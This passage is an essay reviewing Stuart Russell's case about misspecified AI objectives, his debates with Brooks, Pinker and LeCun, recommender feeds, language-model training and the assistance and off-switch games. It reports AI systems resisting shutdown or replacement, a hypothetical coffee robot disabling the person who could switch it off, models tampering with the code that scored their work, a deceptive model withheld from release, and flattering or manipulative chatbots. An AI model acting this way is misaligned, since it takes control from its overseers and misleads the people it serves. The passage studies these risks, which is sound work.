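Midas could have made an exception for food and family, but in Russell's view nobody can list every goal and exception and give each the right weight, as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports. The Helsinki research institute HIIT gives a more ordinary example in *To benefit humans, the best AI is a 'naive' AI*. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee doesn't add that it shouldn't cost a thousand euros, or that nobody should steal it, because other people already know that.

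In 2016 Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that a good robot would ask Midas whether he was sure, point out that "everything" included his food, drink and relatives, and suggest something else. A robot can do this only if it treats the wish as evidence of what Midas wants, rather than as a complete statement of it.

### Brooks on timescales

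The title of Russell's essay refers to an episode in nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell used the story against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that human-level AI was centuries away. Brooks's fullest statement from that month is *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub republished. He told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years. He argued that deep learning could label pictures of cats without any understanding of what a cat is, and that it gave a machine no goals of its own.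 Doug Lenat, a former colleague of Russell's at Stanford, had spent twenty years collecting millions of common-sense facts for a system called Cyc, which still lacked even a simple understanding of the world.

The story of Rutherford and Szilard shows that an expert's confidence is weak evidence about when a conceptual breakthrough will come. One episode from physics can't show that superhuman AI is near. Szilard took until 1939 to demonstrate the first ingredient of a chain reaction, and other experts have been right that something would take a long time. Brooks gave better evidence that expert confidence is a weak guide. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that no one knows when it will come. That conclusion contradicts his own confidence that it would take centuries, a forecast that looks worse now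 than when he made it.

Brooks was also arguing against a different danger. He wrote that a malevolent machine would need an intent to do something and a deep understanding of people, but Russell's argument doesn't require malevolence. Brooks's own example of a robot with unusual "volition", the Roomba vacuum cleaner made by his former company, has the sort of objective that worries Russell. It circles where it hears dirt rattling in its suction system, without understanding that the purpose is to clean somebody's house. This causes no trouble because a Roomba is a very weak optimiser. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the state of the technology, but complained that the wider debate had become about what people associated with the word "AI".

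### Pinker on foolish machines

Pinker had objected in the same Edge discussion that AI takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, natural selection gave humans a desire to dominate, and engineers have no reason to build one into a machine.

MIRI replied that it agreed with Pinker that intelligence is separate from goals, and that this separation was the problem. A machine with no desire to dominate can still have a use for the resources that people depend on. Russell argues similarly in his comment that a system seeks resources only to succeed at its task.

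In his 2019 essay, Pinker called scenarios about misspecified objectives "self-refuting". He thought they required people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that could rewire brains but would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In Pinker's view, intelligence is the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals, and it includes understanding what a speaker means in context. These abilities are therefore not extra features that engineers might forget to add.

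Pinker's point about the foolish AI does not fit well with his other claim. If goals are separate from intelligence, then more intelligence will not supply a goal that the designers left out. The machine dividing 10 units could predict that people would be unhappy with 10 and 0, but it would still choose that split because its score does not count their unhappiness. Understanding what people meant only helps if the machine's objective is to do what they meant. Designers have to choose that objective, and they might well do so. Russell came to recommend something close to it.

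Pinker's argument about the foolish designers is stronger. He points out that engineers in advanced societies test their products and keep improving them, and that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. This is a reason to expect that people will catch many bad objectives in time. But much of that progress came from studying statistics on accidents that society survived. Testing is also less reassuring if a machine makes things better before it makes them worse, or if it is capable enough to behave well while being tested.

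### LeCun and the coffee robot

The best-known dispute over instrumental goals took place on Facebook in 2019. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at the company, had written an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador called "Don't fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Several prominent researchers joined the discussion under LeCun's post. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange, and The Next Web (2019) reported on it.

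Russell and LeCun had disagreed about this before. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not have a drive for self-preservation because nobody would build one in. Russell told Vanity Fair that this was mathematically false, since a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Russell illustrated the point on Facebook with a Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a probability p that the person will switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button even if p is tiny, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or any ill will.

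"However small" holds only if pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, and the discount factor is 0.99, pressing yields 0.99. Ignoring the button yields 0.995 if the person would switch the robot off one time in 200, so the robot leaves that person alone. Zador made a similar point when he said that killing people would be risky for any robot that was not omnipotent, because people would retaliate. Russell replied that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it.

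LeCun had five replies of his own:

- The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- They would also make sure that they could add new terms to the objective when something unforeseen went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack.
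- A second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing resources.

LeCun does not deny in any of these that a robot with only the coffee objective would protect itself. He said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He also said that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. But Russell was right that self-preservation does not have to be built in, and their real disagreement was about whether designers would prevent it.

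If the coffee robot's designers subtract a penalty c for disabling the person, the robot presses the button only when c is smaller than p, so a large enough penalty stops it altogether. LeCun compared safeguards like this to brakes, saying that a car without brakes would kill people but nobody would be so stupid as to leave them out. But a penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an omnipotent robot needn't kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The penalty for disabling a person would not prevent that, and Russell pointed out that the force field was another of the things researchers were trying to avoid.

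Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people were doing so all the time. LeCun then supplied Russell's best example when he wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as an objective. LeCun meant that companies can change an objective quickly when problems appear, while Russell took it as proof that capable people had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. Each had a point, but Facebook's algorithm could not resist the change, so the example is weak evidence about a machine that could.

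Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Russell had called Zador's idea of protector robots "frankly terrifying", and Bengio inferred that this was because they would carry weapons and might have misspecified objectives too. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later sided more often with Russell and Bengio but found the discussion so confused that it might disorient a newcomer.

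### Signs of instrumental goals in current models

LeCun ended one comment by saying that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines. By 2025 researchers could test language models that acted as agents. In some experiments, models interfered with an attempt to shut them down or tried to avoid being replaced, although no one had told them to preserve themselves. The situations were artificial, and how often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions.

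Such results count against the idea that a machine will protect itself only if somebody builds in the instinct. They are less clear as evidence for Russell's mechanism. His coffee robot works out from its reward that it needs to stay on, whereas a language model may be imitating the human writing it was trained on, in which people and fictional robots try to survive. This matters for the remedy because changing the training text might stop the imitation but would not help with the coffee robot.

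In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The case supports Russell's claim that expert designers can build a system that pursues something they did not intend. It also supports Pinker, because the company tested the model and did not release it. It is weaker evidence about instrumental goals, since a model can deceive people without seeking survival or resources.

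### The term "value alignment"

Russell ended his 2014 essay by proposing that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He expected that researchers would need to solve this "value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. He compared it to containment, which is simply part of nuclear fusion research. He thought regulating basic research would be infeasible and misdirected, though by 2026 he wanted governments to certify AI models before release.

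The name caught on first among people who already worked on the problem. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the area, was using "alignment" in 2016 and later renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". As the word spread, it came to mean different things. For Christiano, an AI is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it mistakenly believes the person likes apples, is still aligned in this sense. Others have applied the word to making AI understandable, preserving human agency or producing good results for society as a whole. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* argues that the term merges several distinct problems into one.

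The word "value" also caused confusion. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied to an essay about whether AI could follow universal values when cultures disagree. He objected that the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma, and that a machine could get most real moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. He preferred to speak of human preferences, which include everything people want their future to be like, not only their moral principles.

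By the time of the argument with LeCun, Russell had also rejected one common idea of a solution, writing that there was "no hope" of working out the right value function in advance and putting it into the machine. In October 2026 he said that he regretted having used the term in 2014. According to a Ukrainian report of his interview with The Information, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine perfectly aligned with humans, which knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He considers that unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

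The complaint applies to Russell's own essay. He wrote that human values are very difficult to pin down, then proposed machines provably aligned with them without explaining how anyone could prove that a machine matches values nobody can write down. Christiano's definition avoids the complaint because it allows an aligned machine to be wrong about what people want.

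## The "standard model" of AI and the case against it in "Human Compatible"

In 2014 Russell wanted machines whose values provably matched human ones. Under that proposal, people would still give a machine a fixed objective, as was usual in his field, but they would choose a better one. By 2019 he had come to see fixed objectives themselves as the problem. He called this approach the standard model and wrote *Human Compatible* to argue that AI researchers should abandon it.

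### Their objectives and ours

In the standard model, people build a machine to optimise an objective they supply, and the machine treats that objective as fixed and fully known. A route planner gets a destination and a cost for each road. A reinforcement learner gets a reward function and a discount factor. Both rest on a definition of intelligence that Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces to Aristotle: a machine is intelligent insofar as one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

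The definition comes from theories of how a sensible person behaves. Russell explained the modern version with a pizza example in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll. Suppose someone prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. If they have a plain pizza, they will pay a little to swap it for sausage, pay again to swap that for pineapple, and pay a third time to get the plain one back. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences avoid this and a few similar inconsistencies acts as if they were maximising a utility function.

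The definition works well for people, because their objectives are their own. A machine's objective is whatever somebody wrote down, which may differ from what that person wants. Russell calls the standard model "a mistake" because it applies the definition to machines without allowing for this difference. He would call a machine beneficial insofar as we can expect its actions to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in people's heads, so the machine has to pursue them without being sure what they are.

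In symbols, a machine built on the standard model chooses the action a with the highest expected value of a given utility function U. A machine of the kind Russell wants chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ_θ P(θ | e) × E[U_θ(a)]

where θ runs over the preferences that people might have and e is the evidence about them so far. The standard model is then the special case in which the machine gives one θ a probability of 1.

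A machine that is uncertain about human preferences behaves exactly like a standard one if it can learn nothing more about them. Suppose a medical program must choose between an operation and a drug. There is a 60% chance that the patient cares most about living longer, which makes the operation worth 10 and the drug 4, and a 40% chance that the patient cares most about comfort, which makes the operation worth 0 and the drug 8. On average the operation is worth 6 and the drug 5.6, so a program that can learn nothing more chooses the operation, just as a standard program with those averages as its fixed utilities would. If the program can ask the patient first, it can choose the better treatment for either answer, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Russell therefore sees the main difference between the two models as the information about preferences that a machine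 receives while it is running.

The new diagnosis was also harder to answer. Someone could reply to each example in the 2014 argument by correcting the objective, but Russell later argued that the machine would treat the corrected objective as complete too. This commits him to a stronger claim, that outside games and other artificial tasks, people will almost never state their objectives completely and correctly. He supports this claim with examples and with the difficulty people have in knowing what they want, but he has no proof of it.

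### How standard the standard model is

Russell seems to have first used the phrase "standard model" in print in October 2019, when *Human Compatible* came out. A New York Times essay by Russell (2019) and an article in IEEE Spectrum, which a blogger reposted as *The people who imagine that AI won't kill everybody* (2019), appeared the same month and also use the phrase. In his interview with Ford, published the year before, Russell gave the same account of intelligence but called it "the standard definition".

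Russell thinks the standard model extends beyond AI. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In each case, somebody from outside supplies the function before the mathematics begins.

Economics fits the standard model less well than the other fields do. When economists describe a shopper as maximising utility, they mean the shopper's own utility, so there is no gap between the objective and what the shopper wants. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts with a planner who does not know what people want. An auctioneer, for example, chooses rules that give bidders a reason to reveal how much they value the goods. Russell is right that AI mostly assumed a known objective, but economists had been working for decades on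 problems where the objective is unknown.

Few AI researchers would defend the standard model as a principle. It describes the input their algorithms need. This makes Russell's criticism harder to dispute but also less of an accusation, since a researcher can write a search algorithm that requires a goal without believing that anyone can state every goal.

### The order of the book

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for general readers, though he also hoped to persuade specialists to rethink their assumptions. Chapters 1 to 3 discuss intelligence in people and machines and how AI might progress. Chapters 4 to 6 cover misuse, loss of control and the public debate about risk. The last four chapters present his alternative, based on three principles for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. Russell added an afterword to a 2023 reissue, covering the four years since publication.

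Russell takes the benefits of success seriously, partly because they explain why he doesn't expect anyone to stop developing AI. If AI could give everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country, world output would grow from about $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today. Phasing the technology in over twenty years halves that figure, but it would still be far more than any current investment in AI.

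Russell then discusses what he calls the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. When he had compared humans to gorillas before, he had not explained why people would lose control of machines they had designed. In the book he explains that machines built on the standard model will pursue a wrong objective and resist correction.

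Chapter 6 responds to people who dismiss the risk. Russell used to go through their arguments in his talks but stopped when the list reached about 28, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. Some are easy to answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, but being good at arithmetic doesn't enable a machine to plan in the world. Another is that people can always switch the machine off, but the machine would have a reason to stop them.

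Others say that superhuman AI is impossible, or so distant that nobody needs to think about it. Russell compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. He also finds the claim strange coming from AI researchers, as if the head of a large cancer institute announced that nobody would ever cure cancer. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that a researcher might expect only useful but limited tools. Russell answered that a program that can really read one textbook will be able to read every textbook ever written "before lunch".

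That answer works for tools that have to be general to be useful, such as a program that could practise as a doctor, but not for a route planner or a program that classifies X-rays. The bus driver analogy also assumes that the danger is real, which people who disagree with Russell would dispute.

### Misuse and dependence

Misuse is one of two dangers in the book that do not come from the standard model. The chapter on it covers automated surveillance, autonomous weapons, mass blackmail and fake news, and in all of these the machine may be doing what its owner wants. A machine that pursued "our objectives" would help only if "our" included the victims, and nothing forces a criminal to build one. Russell says in *If We Succeed* that he is less hopeful about enforcement than about agreeing on a safe design. He compares the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate.

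The other danger is that people come to depend on machines so completely that they lose their own abilities. Russell illustrates this with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine looks after everyone and people spend their days listening to one another's lectures. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He thinks they did so mainly because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed, and that the grades, praise and Nobel prizes that reward learning might not survive once the need was gone.

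A machine that understood people's long-term preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. However, Russell expects people to find this tiresome and build machines that are a little more obliging than they should be. His new definition of success does not solve this problem, since those machines would give people what they want, at least for the moment.

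### Feeds that change their users

Russell's example of the standard model already doing harm is the algorithms that decide what people see on social media. Companies typically design them to maximise the probability that a user clicks. According to Russell, the best solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to supply what the user already likes. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. He blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO and the European Union.

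Whether changing users helps an algorithm maximise clicks depends on how far ahead it counts them. Suppose a feed can show item A, which the user clicks with probability 0.10 and which leaves the user unchanged, or item B, which the user clicks with probability 0.08 but which raises their click rate on the next 100 items from 0.10 to 0.12. Counting those later items, A leads to 10.1 expected clicks and B to 12.08. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the whole period therefore shows B, while one that ranks items only by the next click shows A. Any change the second algorithm causes in the user is accidental.

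Many feeds have worked in the second way. YouTube did adopt some reinforcement learning, which Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). But their system counted rewards over only the following 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to learn to keep someone watching but probably too short to learn to radicalize them. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that the mechanism can work in principle, because a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on simulated users learned to shift their preferences. They simulated the users because nobody outside the companies could run the experiment on real ones.

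Evidence that YouTube radicalised people looked fairly strong when Russell was writing. Quanta Magazine reported in 2020 that a researcher who watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies got recommendations for white supremacist videos, and that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on milder right-wing channels later commented on more extreme ones. But they had no access to the recommendations those people received, so they could not tell whether the algorithm had led them there.

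Later studies mostly found weaker effects. In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the browsing of some 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little sign that recommendations systematically led viewers to the far right. Many viewers of far-right videos arrived from elsewhere on the web. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, as expected if the usual algorithm holds attention well, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a platform that imitated YouTube. Slanted recommendations influenced which videos people chose but had little effect on their opinions.

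The most recent result is less reassuring. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. Switching it off did not reverse this, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists they had started to follow. This is evidence that a feed can change its users, but the change was in one political direction. Russell's theory predicts instead that an algorithm optimized only to make users predictable would push people to whichever extreme was nearer.

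None of these experiments lasted for years, and a comparison between two groups of users cannot detect an effect on society as a whole. Even so, Russell stated as fact what was at best a hypothesis, and his political conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

His example does illustrate a misspecified objective. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts that the platform's algorithm chose for them. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), reports that the algorithm amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it picked. The algorithm maximised engagement but users wanted something else, which supports his diagnosis whether or not the algorithm was also changing how they thought.

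### Whether language models fit the diagnosis

Language models are a harder test, because developers do not give them an objective in the way they give one to a chess program. Training has two main stages. In the first, a neural network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) from those before it. The training process adjusts the network to minimise

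−Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which is small when the network gives a high probability to the word that really comes next. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the score for answer y to prompt x, and KL measures how far the new model π has moved from the earlier model π₀. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. Developers have since added other rewards, such as one for code that passes its tests.

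The standard model describes this training well. The reward model is trained on human judgements, but during tuning its score is the whole objective, and that score can be wrong. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising an imperfect score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model to represent what people really want, trained smaller ones on its judgements, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, much as value to people did when a machine shifted everything to x. The KL penalty is partly meant to stop the tuning before that point. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It attributed the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down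 ratings.

The standard model describes the trained system less well. It describes a machine that chooses actions to achieve an objective, but a network that has learned to continue text need not have any objective about the world. In his 2022 essay, Russell mentioned GPT-3, an early large language model, among the standard model's achievements without discussing this mismatch. He did not then expect such systems to lead very far, and thought the field would likely turn back within a decade from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. So far it has done the opposite, and his argument now has to apply to systems he had not expected to matter most.

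In talks from 2023, Russell argued that people write to persuade, to sell things, to win arguments or to be loved, and that a network that imitates their writing well enough may do so by acquiring similar goals, which it may then pursue for itself. He distinguishes this from learning what people want. If a machine learns that its owner likes coffee, it should fetch the owner some coffee, not want the coffee itself. His favourite example of a network pursuing a human goal was a conversation in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

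The conversation fits Russell's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the network continued a conversation that had begun to resemble a certain kind of story and had no goal that lasted beyond the conversation. If Russell is right, these machines are in one way worse than those he criticised in 2019, because nobody chose their objectives and so there is no written objective to inspect.

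Alex Turner, then a researcher at Russell's center, raised a different objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). During training, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led up to it. Turner argued that this gives no general reason to expect the network to pursue reward rather than something else that happened to earn reward in training. If so, the coffee robot, which plans from its reward function, is a poor model of a trained network.

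Russell had already conceded part of this, telling 80,000 Hours in 2020 that common kinds of reinforcement learner contain no representation of their objective. He still called such a system "just an optimizer of that objective". On Turner's view this does not follow, and an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows why. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they trained an agent on a video game in which the reward was a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It was competently pursuing something other than the objective its designers had given it.

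Turner's objection therefore weakens Russell's explanation more than it weakens his worry. If training does not reliably instil the objective that designers write down, writing a perfect one would not be enough. Trained systems also do not always ignore their rewards. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task, which looks much like the behaviour of the machine Russell described.

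A chatbot also resembles Russell's alternative in that it learns what users want from what they type while it is running, and can ask when a request is unclear. Russell told McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI* that the standard model gives people a genie, but they should want a perfect butler, who knows when to ask. Good chatbots often behave like the butler. But developers trained them to produce answers that people rate highly, and nothing in that training requires them to track their uncertainty about a person's preferences.

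### The fourth edition of the textbook

Unlike most critics, Russell had a way to change his field's definition of success, through the textbook he co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence*. In the preface to the fourth edition, published in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, Russell and Norvig (2021) write that earlier editions defined the goal of AI as systems that maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by the designers. They "no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known by the AI system". The system may be uncertain what people want but must still act sensibly.

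They give their reason in a new section of the first chapter, "Beneficial machines". The standard model assumes that people will supply a fully specified objective, but specifying one gets harder as AI moves beyond artificial tasks. For a self-driving car, the objective can't just be to reach the destination safely, because any road carries some risk from other drivers, and a strict safety requirement would keep the car in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how sharply it may brake.

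While AI stayed in the laboratory, designers could correct a bad objective by resetting the system and trying again. Russell and Norvig argue that this no longer works once capable systems are out in the world.

They even find a problem with chess, where the rules supply the objective. A program able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or seize more computing power. They call such behavior a "logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". In a footnote, they cite one of the first chess books, from 1561, in which Ruy López advises players to place the board so the sun is in the opponent's eyes.

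Russell and Norvig's textbook criticizes the standard model more mildly than Russell does in his own writing. It calls the model a useful guide that is "probably not the right model in the long run". It also notes a correction Russell had made to the model decades earlier, that no machine has time to find the perfect action.

Most of the later chapters still use the standard model. The contents list one section on unknown preferences and one on inverse reinforcement learning, together about seven of more than a thousand pages. A short treatment of assistance games and a section on robots that work with people add a little more. Russell acknowledged this to 80,000 Hours just after sending the book to the publisher. He said the opening chapters tell students to think about AI differently, but the authors then have to admit that "all of the technical material" belongs to the old model. Search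 algorithms assume a known goal and known costs, and Markov decision processes assume a known reward.

A student who works through the book will therefore learn that objectives are uncertain and then spend most of two semesters on methods that assume they are known. There was little alternative, because for most branches of AI nobody had yet worked out methods that allow for uncertain objectives. Russell said that he and his colleagues would try to develop them over the next few years. That work was still largely undone when he wrote in his 2022 essay that researchers needed to rebuild search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning, one by one, without assuming a known objective.

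## Machines that are unsure of the objective: assistance games and the off switch

In 2016, before Russell and Norvig revised their textbook, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published two papers with a basic model of a machine that does not know its objective. In one, they defined the task of helping a person whose preferences the machine has to discover. In the other, they worked out when such a machine has reason to let the person switch it off. Russell later condensed the idea into three principles for *Human Compatible*.

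### The three principles

Russell restates the principles in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In slightly different words, they are:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

He had presented an earlier version in an April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. In it, he pointed out that the first principle conflicts with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's machine would protect itself only where its survival is useful to people.

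Under the third principle, the machine treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want and does not copy it, so learning from people who behave badly need not make the machine behave badly. Russell gave the example of a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. A machine that had learned the official's reasons would help with the schooling and would not take bribes itself. Inferring preferences from such imperfect behaviour is a hard problem.

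The second principle is meant to give the machine a reason to ask, wait and accept correction, though explaining why it would do so takes some mathematics.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game with two players, a person H and a robot R. Russell now calls it an assistance game. It has these parts:

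- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of moving to state s′ after the two players act in state s;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive, where θ stands for the person's preferences;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀, which serves as the robot's prior (its belief before it has any evidence). At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A pair of strategies is optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

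The robot learns about θ by watching the person. After seeing an action a, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The last term is the robot's belief about θ before it observes a. The term P(a | θ) is its model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with preferences θ would do a. The main objections to the approach concern what happens when one of these terms is wrong.

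The players need to keep track of only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This makes an assistance game much easier to solve than most games in which players hide things from each other, though it is still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later found a method that is faster by an exponential factor and does not require the person to act perfectly.

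Assistance games differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot's objective is always the person's reward, so it fetches coffee for its owner instead of trying to get some for itself. Second, the person can teach and the robot can ask questions. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

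### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1.00. A robot that expected people to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

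In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody had to program either behavior.

The team also tested teaching in a simulation, using a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game while the robot watched, and then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning throughout. The person either collected as much reward as possible, like an expert, or gave up some reward to take a more informative path. The team compared the two strategies on 500 random sets of preferences, with rewards that depended on 3 features of the grid in one version and 10 in another.

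The main measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot acted on inferred preferences instead of the true ones. The teaching strategy led to less regret and more accurate estimates in both versions. In one example with two valuable areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, while the teacher visited both. In a follow-up, the robot did best when it expected the person to be good but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, many different preferences would have led to the same path.

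The "person" in this experiment was a program that knew how the robot learned. The result therefore shows that a teacher who can calculate what the robot will infer does better than an expert who ignores it, but it doesn't show how well ordinary people would teach. The team acknowledges that the optimal solution requires the two players to agree on their strategies beforehand, which is not feasible in reality.

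*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identifies another simplification. The definition allows the person to transmit θ to the robot, which could then use ordinary reinforcement learning, and this might be an efficient solution. But if people could do this, they would not need an assistance game, so the model leaves out some of the difficulty of communicating what they want.

### The off-switch game

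The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in a paper they first posted in November 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from Alan Turing's suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The robot does not know U but has beliefs about it. It can do one of three things:

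- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

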